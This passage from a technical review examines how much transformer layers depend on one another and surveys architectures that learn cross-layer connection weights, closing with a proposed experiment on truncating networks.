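Because the measure takes the maximum over tokens, low values are more informative than high ones. If skipping a layer changes a later layer's write by 5% at 999 tokens and by 90% at one, the maximum is 0.9, while the average is about 0.05. A high value for two early layers might therefore come from a single token. A low value means that skipping the layer had no large effect at any tested token, so the evidence that late layers influence each other weakly is better than the evidence that early layers have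 a strong influence.

A larger sample can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, though, and ten mathematics problems might not include the rare cases it was meant to capture. The division can also mislead, because even a tiny change gives a high ratio at a position where layer $m$ writes almost nothing.

A more serious limit is that each run skips only one layer, so weak influence between pairs of layers doesn't show that late layers are independent as a group. Suppose that skipping any one of 20 late layers changes a later layer's write by 10%. Skipping all 20 would change it by about 45% if the individual changes were at right angles, and by 200% if they all pointed the same way. Later layers may also compensate for a missing one, which would make the dependence look weaker than it is.

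### Running layers side by side

A better test of the group is to let several layers read the same state and then add up their writes. For the layers from $s$ to $e$, the result is

$$h_e = h_{s-1} + \sum_{m=s}^{e} g_m(h_{s-1})$$

All the layers still run, but no layer in the group receives another's output. If these layers were fully independent of each other, the model's output would be the same as usual.

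*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B with some of its layers run in parallel or in random order, without further training. Running about ten layers in parallel, from 17 to 27, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3. Running layers 15 to 25 in random order raised it from 6.2 to 9.1. Running layers 4 to 29 in pairs also raised it to 9.1. The two layers in each pair received the same input, and each pair's output went to the next pair.

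An increase from 6.2 to 9.3 adds 0.41 to the loss, so the layers depend on each other somewhat. But the damage is modest for a model in which ten layers no longer receive each other's output. Calvo González and colleagues found that deleting even one layer did more harm than running a pair side by side. In this part of the network, a layer's output matters more than whether the next few layers receive it.

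*CQIL* (Zou, Wang et al., 2024) tested one layer at a time in LLaMA-7B by giving it the state from $k$ layers earlier. The layer's input then lacks what the $k$ layers just below it added, but those additions stay in the residual stream. With $k = 1$, most middle layers tolerated the change, but the bottom and top layers did not.

Zou and colleagues measured perplexity, not the change in the layer's write. As they point out, the top layers connect directly to the output, so even a small error in their writes may affect the prediction. The top layers' sensitivity may therefore be weaker evidence against late independence than it seems.

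They then split layers 19 to 58 of the 60-layer LLaMA-33B into groups of four and ran the layers in each group in parallel, except that each MLP also received the attention output of the layer before it. The average score on ten tests fell only from 71.7 to 69.3, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.2% to 52.0%. Finetuning on half a billion tokens almost restored the original performance.

Calculation suffers more when layers can't use each other's output. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel. Scores declined gradually on every test except GSM8K, where they fell steeply, and one example suggested that the errors were in the arithmetic. The experiment probably exaggerates how much the layers depend on each other, because it averaged their outputs instead of adding up their writes. With ten layers, averaging reduces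 the combined write to a tenth of the sum.

This could explain why running the layers in reverse order did less harm than running them side by side, since in reverse order each layer contributes its full write. Passing the averaged result through the same layers three times also helped. The repeats let each layer's output depend on what the others wrote, but they also restored some of the size lost in averaging.

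The GSM8K result seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found little influence among late layers on the same dataset. But many of the middle layers are in the first half of the network, where Csordás and colleagues did find strong influence. A small change in what a layer writes can also be enough to change a digit. Treating late layers as independent can therefore approximate the vectors they write well but the answers that depend on those vectors poorly.

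### Direct effects between layers

Skipping layer $s$ also affects later layers indirectly, through the layers in between. To measure direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues subtracted the write of layer $s$ from the input of layer $m$ alone:

$$d_{s\to m} = \frac{\lVert g_m(h_{m-1}) - g_m(h_{m-1} - g_s)\rVert}{\lVert g_m(h_{m-1})\rVert}$$

where $g_s$ is the write of layer $s$ in the normal run. (The formula in the paper subtracts the whole state $h_s$, but the text describes removing only the layer's contribution.)

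The resulting maps of layer pairs have bright spots where one layer strongly affects another, which can be many layers away. The maps of effects on future tokens have sparse bright spots, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to mechanisms that span several layers and tokens. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

These maps are the best support here for the few-layers version, because they suggest some late layers read much more from certain layers than from others. But they don't show that a late layer could work without the others. Suppose removing layer 12 changes the write of layer 60 by 40%, and removing any one of the other 58 earlier layers changes it by 5%. If those 58 small changes add together and are at right angles to each other, removing all 58 layers would change the write by 38%, about as much as removing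 layer 12. To support the few-layers version, an experiment would have to keep only the writes of the strongly connected layers and replace all the other earlier writes with their averages.

### Do multi-step questions use deeper layers?

Some questions require a chain of facts, such as who married the author of a book. The model must first identify the author, often called the bridge entity, and then find the author's spouse. Each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so later steps should happen in later layers. If they do, the late layers depend on the particular layers that produced the intermediate answer.

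Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score. Let $e_l$ be the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on the later layers at future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by this effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,e_l}{\sum_{l} e_l}$$

If questions that need more steps make more use of late layers, their score should be higher. The researchers tested this on MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions with different numbers of steps, and on MATH problems of different difficulty. They used 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with either the number of steps or the difficulty.

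Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state, to find how deep into the network that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers and operators mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and those used in later steps did not stay important any deeper into the network than those used in earlier steps. They conclude that the models don't solve such problems by using the result of one step in the next.

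Several other studies found that late layers do depend mainly on some of the earlier layers. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), when a model answers a two-part question, the lower layers find the answer to the first part, called the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to answer the second. When a model answered wrongly, feeding a state from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. This suggests that the model had found the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it.

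*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports the same order in four-step questions. Changing the states at different depths showed that shallower layers handled the earlier steps and deeper layers the later ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity was already likely by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer began to rise in later layers. The arithmetic prompt is another example, with 21, then 42, then 49 appearing in the J-lens.

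*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the order of events. It argues that models recall several related entities at once and then pick out the answer, instead of working one step at a time. On this account, feeding a late state back into an early layer helps because it makes the right entities easier to recall.

The depth score could also miss a chain, because it measures only effects on future tokens. A flat score is therefore weak evidence against composition. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, only the last position before the answer consistently held all the bridge entities. If one layer writes an intermediate result at that position and a later layer reads it there, the first token of the answer depends on the chain even if the chain affects no future tokens.

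The result also depends on training. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these used deeper layers for later steps, but finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems made only a marginal difference. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports higher depth scores on both MATH and MQuAKE for models that gained layers during training. Late layers therefore tend to be independent in models trained in the usual way, but the residual architecture does not make them so.

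### What layers compute only together

If layers were nearly independent, as the ensemble view suggests, the effect of two layers together would be the sum of their separate effects. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how far this is from true. For a set of layers $T$, let $F^S(h)$ be the result of starting from state $h$ and running only the layers in $S$, in their usual order. The *connected component* of $T$ is

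$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,F^S(h)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of layers in $T$. For two layers, this means running both, subtracting the result of each one alone, and adding back the starting state, which has been subtracted once too often.

Suppose that the state is a single number, $h = 4$. Layer 1 always writes $g_1 = 2$, and layer 2 writes half of what it reads, $g_2(h) = h/2$. The four results are:

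| Layers that run | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 + 2 = 6, then 6 + 3 | 9 |
| Layer 1 only | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Layer 2 only | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

The connected component is $9 - 6 - 6 + 4 = 1$. Layer 2 writes 3 when layer 1 has run and 2 when it hasn't, and the component is the difference, the part of layer 2's write that exists only because of layer 1. Kim and Lim divide the size of the component by the size of the last layer's write, which gives $1/3$ here. For two adjacent layers, this is the same ratio as $e_{s\to m}$ before Csordás and colleagues take the maximum.

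With three or more layers, the component leaves out everything that a smaller group can explain. If layers 1 and 2 both write constants and layer 3 writes half of what it reads, layer 3 depends on both, but the component for all three is zero because their effects on layer 3 add. A large value means the last layer responds to the combination. The ratio can be greater than 1 because the parts can partly cancel, so it isn't a share of the write.

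Kim and Lim followed this ratio through the training of seven models, using text from Wikipedia. The table shows the average over all groups of adjacent layers at the first and last available checkpoints. For the Pythia models, the first checkpoint is the untrained network.

| Model | Pairs, first | Pairs, last | Groups of three, first | Groups of three, last | Groups of six, first | Groups of six, last |
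|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

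At the start of training, the values for pairs are about what the growth of the residual stream alone would produce. If all the writes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and each layer just copies its normalised input, adjacent pairs in a 32-layer network average about 0.27. Trained layers depend on each other more than random ones do. Training nearly doubled the values for pairs and multiplied those for groups of six by 14 to 64. In Pythia 1.4B, the increase began only after about two billion tokens.

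To test whether the connected component affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the connected component raised perplexity more than the control did in all 35 comparisons, which covered seven models and groups of two to six layers.

The gap varied widely. For groups of three in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 without the component and by a factor of 2 in the control. For groups of four in Amber 7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

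A random vector is a weak control. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, it is almost at right angles to any particular direction that the later layers or the readout use, so most of it has little effect. Removing an equally long piece of the layer's ordinary write might do as much damage as removing the connected component. The test shows that the component isn't noise, but it doesn't show that joint computation matters more than the rest of what layers write.

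The experiment also tests only adjacent layers, so it can't show whether layer 30 depends on layer 5. It therefore provides little evidence for or against the few-layers version, which concerns how a late layer's dependence is spread across all the layers below it.

In five of the seven models, though, the pair of layers with the highest ratio was near the top of the network, which weakens the case that late layers are independent of each other. The highest ratio can't be lower than the average, so each of these models has at least one late layer whose write changes by more than half its length when the layer before it is missing. For groups of four layers, the strongest interactions were in the early layers in every model except Amber.

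Depending on other layers is also different from being important. In Pythia 1B, deleting the adjacent pair with the lowest ratio, which was at the start of the network, raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while deleting the pair with the highest ratio raised it only to 91.

### Which components does a neuron read?

All these experiments treat each layer as a unit, but layers can be divided into smaller parts. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP computes one number from the stream, then adds to the stream a fixed vector multiplied by a function of that number. Attention outputs can also be split into fixed vectors with varying strengths. The stream is then a sum of many small components, and a late neuron might depend on only some of them.

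Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested this on four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Let component $j$ write the vector $u_j$ with strength $c_j$, and let $w$ be the neuron's input weights. If $Z$ is the number by which normalisation divides the stream, the neuron's input is

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j c_j\,\langle w, u_j\rangle + b$$

where $\langle w,u_j\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when $u_j$ lies along the direction that the neuron responds to, and $b$ is a constant. The relevance of component $j$ to the neuron is the variance of its term in this sum:

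$$R_j = \langle w,u_j\rangle^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_j/Z)$$

A component gets a low score if its vector is nearly at right angles to $w$, or if its strength hardly varies. In the second case the neuron may rely on the component, but replacing it with its average makes little difference.

For each neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the components with the highest scores, along with the token's embedding, and replaced the strengths of all the others with their averages. If $K$ is the set of kept components and $\bar c_j$ is an average strength, the neuron's input becomes

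$$\tilde z = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_{j\in K} c_j\,\langle w,u_j\rangle + \sum_{j\notin K}\bar c_j\,\langle w,u_j\rangle\Big) + b$$

The set $K$ is the same for every text. The change affects only this neuron's input and doesn't pass through other layers, so this tests direct dependence.

The metric was AUROC, which here is the chance that the altered input is higher at a random position where the neuron was originally active than at a random position where it wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only 5% of the components kept, AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers. With a random 25% kept, it was only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layer of each model.

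So the few-components version holds fairly well for individual neurons in these models. But a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL can draw on about 378,000 components, so even 5% is almost 19,000. Many of these are inactive for any given text, and setting all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons to a typical inactive value hardly changed the results. Knittel and Pfister regard their percentages as upper bounds, since a better selection method might need fewer components.

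The test might also be too lenient. The value of $Z$ comes from the unaltered model, so it carries some information about the missing components. And AUROC measures only whether the neuron is active in the right places, but an MLP's write depends on how active each neuron is.

The more important limitation is that each neuron uses its own set of earlier components. A layer with 6,400 neurons might use nearly all the components even if each neuron uses only 5%. Knittel and Pfister's comparisons suggest that the sets do differ, because the results were much worse when they ranked the components by variance alone, which gives every neuron the same set. A late layer therefore needs more of the earlier components than any one of its neurons does.

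To see whether the errors add up, they applied the masks to every MLP in the network at once and measured perplexity. Attention and the readout could still read the whole stream. With 75% of the components kept, perplexity barely changed, although random masks of the same size clearly increased it. As the masks became stricter, perplexity rose faster, and the chosen sets lost their advantage over the ranking by variance alone. This happened at these points:

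| Model | Share of components kept when the advantage shrinks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | Between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 large and XL | About 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Between 25% and 15% |

So the 5% that was enough for a single neuron is not enough for the whole network. The larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share than the smaller ones, perhaps because errors pass through more layers. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how sparse the dependence is in models with 70 billion.

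### Which layers supply the components?

Knittel and Pfister also counted how many of the chosen components came from each earlier layer when they kept 15% of them. The layers just below a neuron usually supplied more than their share. Some layers supplied many components to neurons throughout the later layers, and in GPT-2 these supplying layers were mostly in the upper half. Qwen2.5-0.5B drew more on attention outputs, especially in its early and middle layers. In three of the five models, almost none of the chosen components came from the first layer's attention.

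This unevenness gives some support to the few-layers version, since the earlier layers are not all equally useful to later ones. But the chosen components came from many layers, and no experiment here kept a few layers whole and averaged out the rest. Networks that learn a weight for each connection between layers provide more direct evidence.

The chosen components come disproportionately from nearby layers, which counts against late independence because the layers just below a late neuron are also late. However, the chosen 15% includes components with low scores, and a layer could supply hundreds of these without changing the neuron's input much.

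### Do the results conflict?

A neuron can depend on a small share of the components in earlier layers without depending much on any one layer. Suppose it reads from 40 layers with 1,000 components each, and that 50 components in each layer contribute equally while the others contribute nothing. Keeping those 2,000 components, 5% of the total, preserves the neuron's input exactly. Skipping any one layer removes only a fortieth of the contributions, so a test that skips one layer at a time would show weak dependence on every layer. The neuron would not depend mainly on a few layers, since keeping four whole layers would preserve only a tenth of the contributions.

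The results of Csordás and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Kim and Lim, because both groups use the same ratio for adjacent layers. Kim and Lim found averages of 0.52 to 0.80, while Csordás and colleagues took the maximum and still describe the influence of late layers on each other as low. A maximum can't be lower than an average over the same tokens, so this difference in aggregation makes the disagreement larger.

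Model depth explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. If all the writes have equal length and are at right angles, removing one of 16 moves the stream vector by about 25% of its length, and removing one of 60 moves it by about 13%. Kim and Lim's models have 16 to 32 layers, whereas Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Kim and Lim also average over the whole network, including early layers, where both studies found strong dependence. Csordás and colleagues describe a late layer's influence on all the layers above it, which could be low overall even if the next layer is strongly affected.

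The deletion tests raise a similar problem. Removing the connected component of two adjacent layers leaves $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$, the same output as running the two layers side by side. Kim and Lim report that this multiplied perplexity by 2.3 in Amber 7B, 6.6 in Pythia 6.9B and 218 in OLMo 1B. When Calvo González and colleagues did the same to 13 pairs at once in Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.5.

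The most likely reason is that Calvo González and colleagues left out the first three layers and the last three. They found that shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more harm than shuffling the layers in between. Kim and Lim give one figure for each model and group size, so a few pairs at the ends of the network could account for most of the damage. The models also differ, and Amber, the least affected of the seven in this test, might be closer to Llama 2.

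If this explanation is right, late independence is a reasonable approximation for the layers between roughly the middle of a network and its last few, at least when predicting ordinary text. It fails for the last few layers, which depend more on the layers just below them, and it is unreliable for arithmetic. Even where it holds, a truncated network lacks layers needed for the prediction.

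## Which earlier layers do networks use when they can learn the connections?

In an ordinary residual network, every layer receives the unweighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. A layer can respond more to some directions in that sum than to others, but it can't turn down the whole output of, say, layer 3. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes early outputs as still present in the sum but no longer individually addressable. Some architectures instead give each layer a separate learned weight for each earlier output. These weights are direct but imperfect evidence on the subset claim, because they show how much of each earlier output a layer takes in when that amount is learned rather than fixed.

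Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$. The input to layer $l$ is then

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

where $\alpha_{l,i}$ is the weight that layer $l$ gives to output $i$. If each $v_i$ is a write and every weight is 1, this is the ordinary residual stream.

### Writes and states

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) raises the question of what the $v_i$ should be. Some designs use the writes $g_i$. Others use whole states, which already contain earlier writes, so the same weights mean something different in the two cases. If the $v_i$ are states, an ordinary transformer gives a weight of 1 to the latest state and 0 to all the others, yet each layer still receives everything written below it. A layer that gives large weights to nearby states can therefore still depend on every earlier layer.

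Weights on states can also cancel. If a layer gives weight 1 to $h_{10}$ and −1 to $h_5$, and both are ordinary running sums, its input is exactly the sum of what layers 6 to 10 wrote. The weight of −1 removes everything that the first five layers wrote, even though the layer seems to read layer 5 strongly.

### Weights that are the same for every token

In *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a 30-layer encoder, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. The model normalised earlier states to a standard size and gave each layer a weighted sum of them. The early layers used most of the states available to them. The connections became sparser with depth, and most of the large weights were on nearby layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers need everything below them because little information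 is available yet.

The plot of the learned weights hides those below 0.1 or below 5% of the largest in the row, so the late layers may look sparser than they are. The learned weights seem to have improved performance mainly by making a deeper encoder trainable. On English–German translation, the 30-layer model with learned weights scored 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best ordinary model of the same type had 20 layers and scored 28.9, while a 20-layer model with learned weights scored 28.8.

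Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, weighted the writes instead. Their model, ELC-BERT, has 12 layers and learns from at most 100 million words. The weights for each layer are positive and add up to 1. In the version whose weights they analysed, every write had the same length and all the weights started equal, so neither the starting point nor differences in length can explain the pattern:

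- Layers 1 to 5 gave unusually high weight to the embedding.
- Layers 6 to 10 virtually ignored the embedding and layers 1 to 3. They read mainly the previous three layers, along with layers 4 and 5.
- Layer 11 was similar but gave more weight to layer 4.
- Layer 12 resembled layer 11, except that the embedding had its third-highest weight.

Of the learned patterns, this one most clearly supports the few-layers version of the subset claim. But layer 10 has only ten possible sources, and it still uses about five of them. Charpentier and Samuel didn't report removing the low-weight connections to test whether the model works without them.

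ELC-BERT won both tracks it entered in BabyLM, a competition for models trained on little text, but its results were mixed compared with the same model without layer weights. On the larger dataset, it scored lower on a test of grammar (85.3% vs. 85.8%) and higher on a set of language-understanding tasks (78.3% vs. 77.9%), though scores on those tasks varied by several points between runs. It also did better on a test of whether a model generalises from linguistic features or superficial ones.

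*DenseFormer* (Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied fixed weights to the states of much deeper language models. This lowered a 48-layer model's perplexity from 18.61 to 17.84, about the same as that of an ordinary 72-layer model. Rescaling each skip connection without access to earlier states lowered it only to 18.45, so most of the gain came from the extra connections.

The learned pattern was very similar at 48 and 72 layers and across training runs. Each layer gave high weight to the latest state and the few before it. The embedding also had large weights, positive in early layers and negative in late ones. Near the end of the network, each layer in one group gave high weight to all the earlier layers in that group. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the negative weights remove the current token when the model starts predicting the next one. This explanation fits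 the shift Lys and colleagues found in ordinary transformers.

### Removing the small weights

Most of DenseFormer's weights on distant layers are small, but there is good evidence that its late layers need more than the few sources with large weights. When Pagliardini and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero after training, perplexity rose sharply once they had removed more than 15%. In a 48-layer model, 15% is fewer than 200 of the 1,224 weights. The test removes weights throughout the network, so errors that build up from layer to layer can contribute to the rise.

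They also trained 48-layer models with fewer connections from the start:

| Connections available during training | Perplexity | Share of DenseFormer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.61 | 0% |
| All earlier states, but only after the last layer | 18.33 | 36% |
| The last four states and the embedding | 18.28 | 43% |
| Every fourth state, mixed after every fifth layer | 17.87 | 96% |
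| All earlier states, after every layer | 17.84 | 100% |

Keeping the last four states and the embedding preserves many of the full model's largest weights, but less than half of the gain. A regular pattern with 5% of the connections preserves almost all of the gain, apparently because its connections span the whole network. So a network can work well with few direct connections if it trains with only those, even though a network trained with all of them can't lose many afterwards without getting worse.

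### Weights that change with the token

The weights in all three of these models are fixed after training. *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) computes new weights for each token from the state the network has reached. It also gives each layer four separate mixtures of the earlier states. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, then copies the values of the tokens whose keys match. The query, key and value each have their own mixture, and the fourth mixture replaces the residual stream.

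A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with these connections had a perplexity of 6.29, against 6.63 without them. This equalled the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which takes about 2.5 times as much computation to train. In smaller models with 405 million parameters, Xiao and colleagues separated the effects of the changes:

| Connections | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.68 |
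| One mixture, fixed weights | 11.44 |
| Four mixtures, fixed weights | 11.27 |
| One mixture, weights set for each token | 11.09 |
| Four mixtures, weights set for each token | 10.83 |

Letting the weights vary by token gave more than twice the improvement of a single mixture. The best set of earlier layers for a late layer to use therefore seems to depend on the token.

Long connections also mattered. A version that could read only the last eight states and the embedding had a worse trade-off between speed and perplexity than versions that skipped some states but covered the whole depth. Xiao and colleagues say that the value mixture benefits most from the extra connections, but in their results, perplexity was slightly higher when those connections were removed from the residual mixture (11.14) than when they were removed from the value mixture (11.05).

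*DAGFormer* (Yang, Hao and Zhai, 2026) uses a small separate network that reads the text and plans every layer's connections before the main network runs. Each attention head has its own connection weights for its query, key and value. A second component then adjusts the planned weights at each layer, using the state that the layer receives.

They also trained the earlier designs on the same data, which allows a fairer comparison than each design's own results. The table gives the loss on held-out Wikipedia text:

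| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | DenseFormer | MUDDFormer | DAGFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 4.997 | 5.027 | 4.974 | 4.711 |
| 150 million | 4.268 | 4.246 | 4.041 | 4.085 |
| 300 million | 3.808 | 3.745 | 3.649 | 3.544 |
| 1 billion | 3.569 | 3.513 | 3.423 | 3.307 |

DAGFormer's perplexity was 17% to 25% lower than an ordinary transformer's. Part of this improvement comes from its extra parameters. Adding the same number of parameters to an ordinary transformer closed 70% to 89% of the gap for a 75-million-parameter model, but at most 42% for a 150-million-parameter model. DAGFormer also took 1.8 times as long to process a prompt at the largest size. With about the same total training computation, a one-billion-parameter DAGFormer trained on 5 billion tokens still beat an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on 10 billion.

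In the two larger models, the immediately preceding state received 17% to 61% of the total weight for queries, 12% to 45% for keys and 2% to 24% for values. Attention copies values between tokens, so most of what it copied came directly from states before that one. In each head, only two to five sources had more than 5% of the largest weight. This supports the few-layers version less strongly than it seems to, because the loss rose by 0.27 when Yang and colleagues set the smallest quarter of the weights to zero in the 300-million-parameter model. That increase is slightly more than DAGFormer's whole advantage over the ordinary transformer. Removing half of the weights raised the loss by about 1.8.

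DAGFormer's choice of layers varies by token mainly through its layer-by-layer adjustments, while the planner's output is almost fixed. Replacing the planner's output with its average at each position in the text raised the loss by at most 0.005 in the two larger models. Doing the same to the adjustments raised it by 0.4 to 0.7, so the trained network needs them to vary.

The planner may need the text mainly to learn good weights. In a 75-million-parameter model without the adjustments, the planner alone achieved about 90% of the full gain, and averaging its output at each position then raised the loss by only 0.01 to 0.02. A table of fixed weights trained from the start achieved less than a quarter of the planner's gain. A good set of fixed weights therefore seems to exist, at least at this size, but ordinary training has trouble finding it unless the weights can vary during training.

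### Attention over earlier layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the residual sum with attention over the outputs of earlier layers. In this design, each attention part and each MLP counts as a separate layer, and the sources are writes. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the weights in a form equivalent to

$$\alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

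where $q_l$ is a vector that layer $l$ learns during training. The vector is the same for every token, but the writes $v_i$ aren't, so the weights still vary by token. As Raschka, in *attention residuals*, points out, $q_l$ starts at zero and all the weights start equal. Each layer at first receives the ordinary sum divided by the number of sources, and its own normalisation cancels the division. Training therefore begins with an ordinary transformer, and any preference among layers is learned.

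Storing every write takes a lot of memory in a large model, so Chen and colleagues also introduce a block version. It adds up the writes within each block of layers as usual, then applies attention to the block totals. They used the method in a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and report better results on every task they evaluated. According to calwoo's summary in *Attention Residuals*, the block version's advantage is equivalent to training with 1.25 times the computation. Other developers have since adopted it, including those of the 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

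*DepthBench* (2026) examined which earlier outputs the block version uses in models with 16, 24 and 32 layers. Until the first block was complete, layers gave almost no weight to that block's running total and kept using the embedding instead. The earliest layers therefore worked nearly independently of each other, whereas the early layers of ordinary transformers depend strongly on each other. Recent outputs began to receive substantial weight only after the first block. *DepthBench* suggests that this pattern may be why the block version stops improving as models get deeper.

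Later layers don't all weight the earlier outputs in the same way. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) trained a 10-billion-parameter model in which each layer reads four different mixtures of those outputs. After the first block, two of the four mixtures that feed the MLPs gave high weight to the embedding, while the other two gave it little. Both of these models combine layer outputs into blocks, so their weights can't show whether a late layer needs layer 9 or another layer in the same block.

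### Small weights on large vectors

How much an output contributes to the sum depends on both its weight and its length. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 40 adds a vector of length 2, while a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 1. For this reason, Charpentier and Samuel analysed the version of ELC-BERT whose outputs have equal length. In *Attention Residuals*, normalisation stops an output's length from affecting its weight, but the sum still uses the original output, so a long output can contribute a lot even with a small weight.

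The removal tests on DenseFormer and DAGFormer deleted the connections with the smallest weights, which are not always the ones that contribute least. States grow with depth, so some of the deleted connections may have carried large vectors. Both models might tolerate more deletions if the tests ranked connections by the length of the weighted vector.

Even the weighted vector shows only what a layer receives. The layer's output may not depend on most of the vector's directions, or may depend only on a part that is the same for every input. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) therefore tested the block version of attention residuals by blocking groups of sources and measuring the effect. As a control, it added similar connections, with a built-in preference for recent layers, to an ordinary trained model. The control's weights reproduced that preference, so a map of weights can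 look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing about which layers to read. In a model trained with the connections from the start, blocking sources revealed three distinct effects, each confined to part of the network.

### Selectable connections change the network

A network that learns which earlier layers to use may also organise its layers differently. In DenseFormer, the state stayed similar to the current token's embedding through the early layers and became much less similar near the end, whereas in an ordinary transformer the similarity fell very early and stayed low. Xiao and colleagues found that the inputs of neighbouring late layers in Pythia 2.8B had a cosine similarity above 0.97, while those in their modified version were more distinct, especially for values. Attention heads in the modified version were also about 2.4 times as likely to focus on something other than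 the opening tokens or punctuation, where heads often attend when no token is relevant.

These differences make it risky to draw conclusions about an ordinary model such as Llama from the learned connection weights. A layer in DenseFormer can read an early state directly, so the layers in between don't have to preserve it. In an ordinary transformer, the same information has to stay readable in the residual stream while every intermediate layer adds to it, and those layers may learn to maintain or amplify it. A late layer could then depend on many intermediate outputs that it would have ignored if its connections had been learned.

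## What experiments would support or refute the two claims?

Few experiments so far were designed to test either claim. Most were designed to make models faster or to explain particular computations, so they often kept the final layer, trained the model after removing layers, or covered only one kind of task. Existing methods could test each claim directly, but each test needs a standard of success fixed in advance.

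### Testing the truncation claim

Take a 32-layer language model and cut it after layer 8, 16, 24 or 28. At each cut, test three versions of the shortened model:

1. *Original readout.* Apply the readout to $h_l$ with no training.
2. *Trained affine map.* Put a trained map $A_l h_l + b_l$ before the readout, as in the tuned lens, and keep all other weights frozen.
3. *Healing.* Finetune the remaining layers for a short time.

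Only the version with the original readout tests the claim itself; the other two help explain why the model fails if it does. If the affine map restores performance, $h_l$ already contained the information the readout uses, but in a different format. If only healing restores it, the remaining layers had to change what they compute. A version that trains only the vector $b_l$, which Belrose and colleagues describe as a step towards the tuned lens, would show how much of the failure comes from losing the average of the late layers' writes.

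The shortened model should then pass four tests:

| Measure | Passing score |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | At most 0.1 above the full model's (about 10% higher perplexity) |
| Top-1 agreement with the full model | At least 90% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | At least 95% of the full model's margin over chance |
| Tasks where the model writes the answer | At least 90% of the full model's score |

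These thresholds are judgement calls, and other thresholds might suit a particular use better. Fixing them before the experiment matters more than their exact values, because afterwards one can usually find some measure that makes a shortened model look good.

If the original readout passed all four tests at layer 24 or earlier in several model families, that would strongly support the claim. Passing only at layer 28 would support a weaker claim, that the last eighth of the network is dispensable. Failing at all four cuts would refute the claim for that model. If the model passed only the multiple-choice test, the early layers would work as a nearly complete model for choosing among given answers but not for predicting or writing text.

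Some models would clearly fail. Removing just the final layer of Llama-2-7B raised its loss by 0.56, more than five times the limit, and the first halves of three Llama models had perplexities between 507 and 110,000. The outcome is less certain for newer models cut at layers 24 and 28, where the experiment would take all four measures on the same model.

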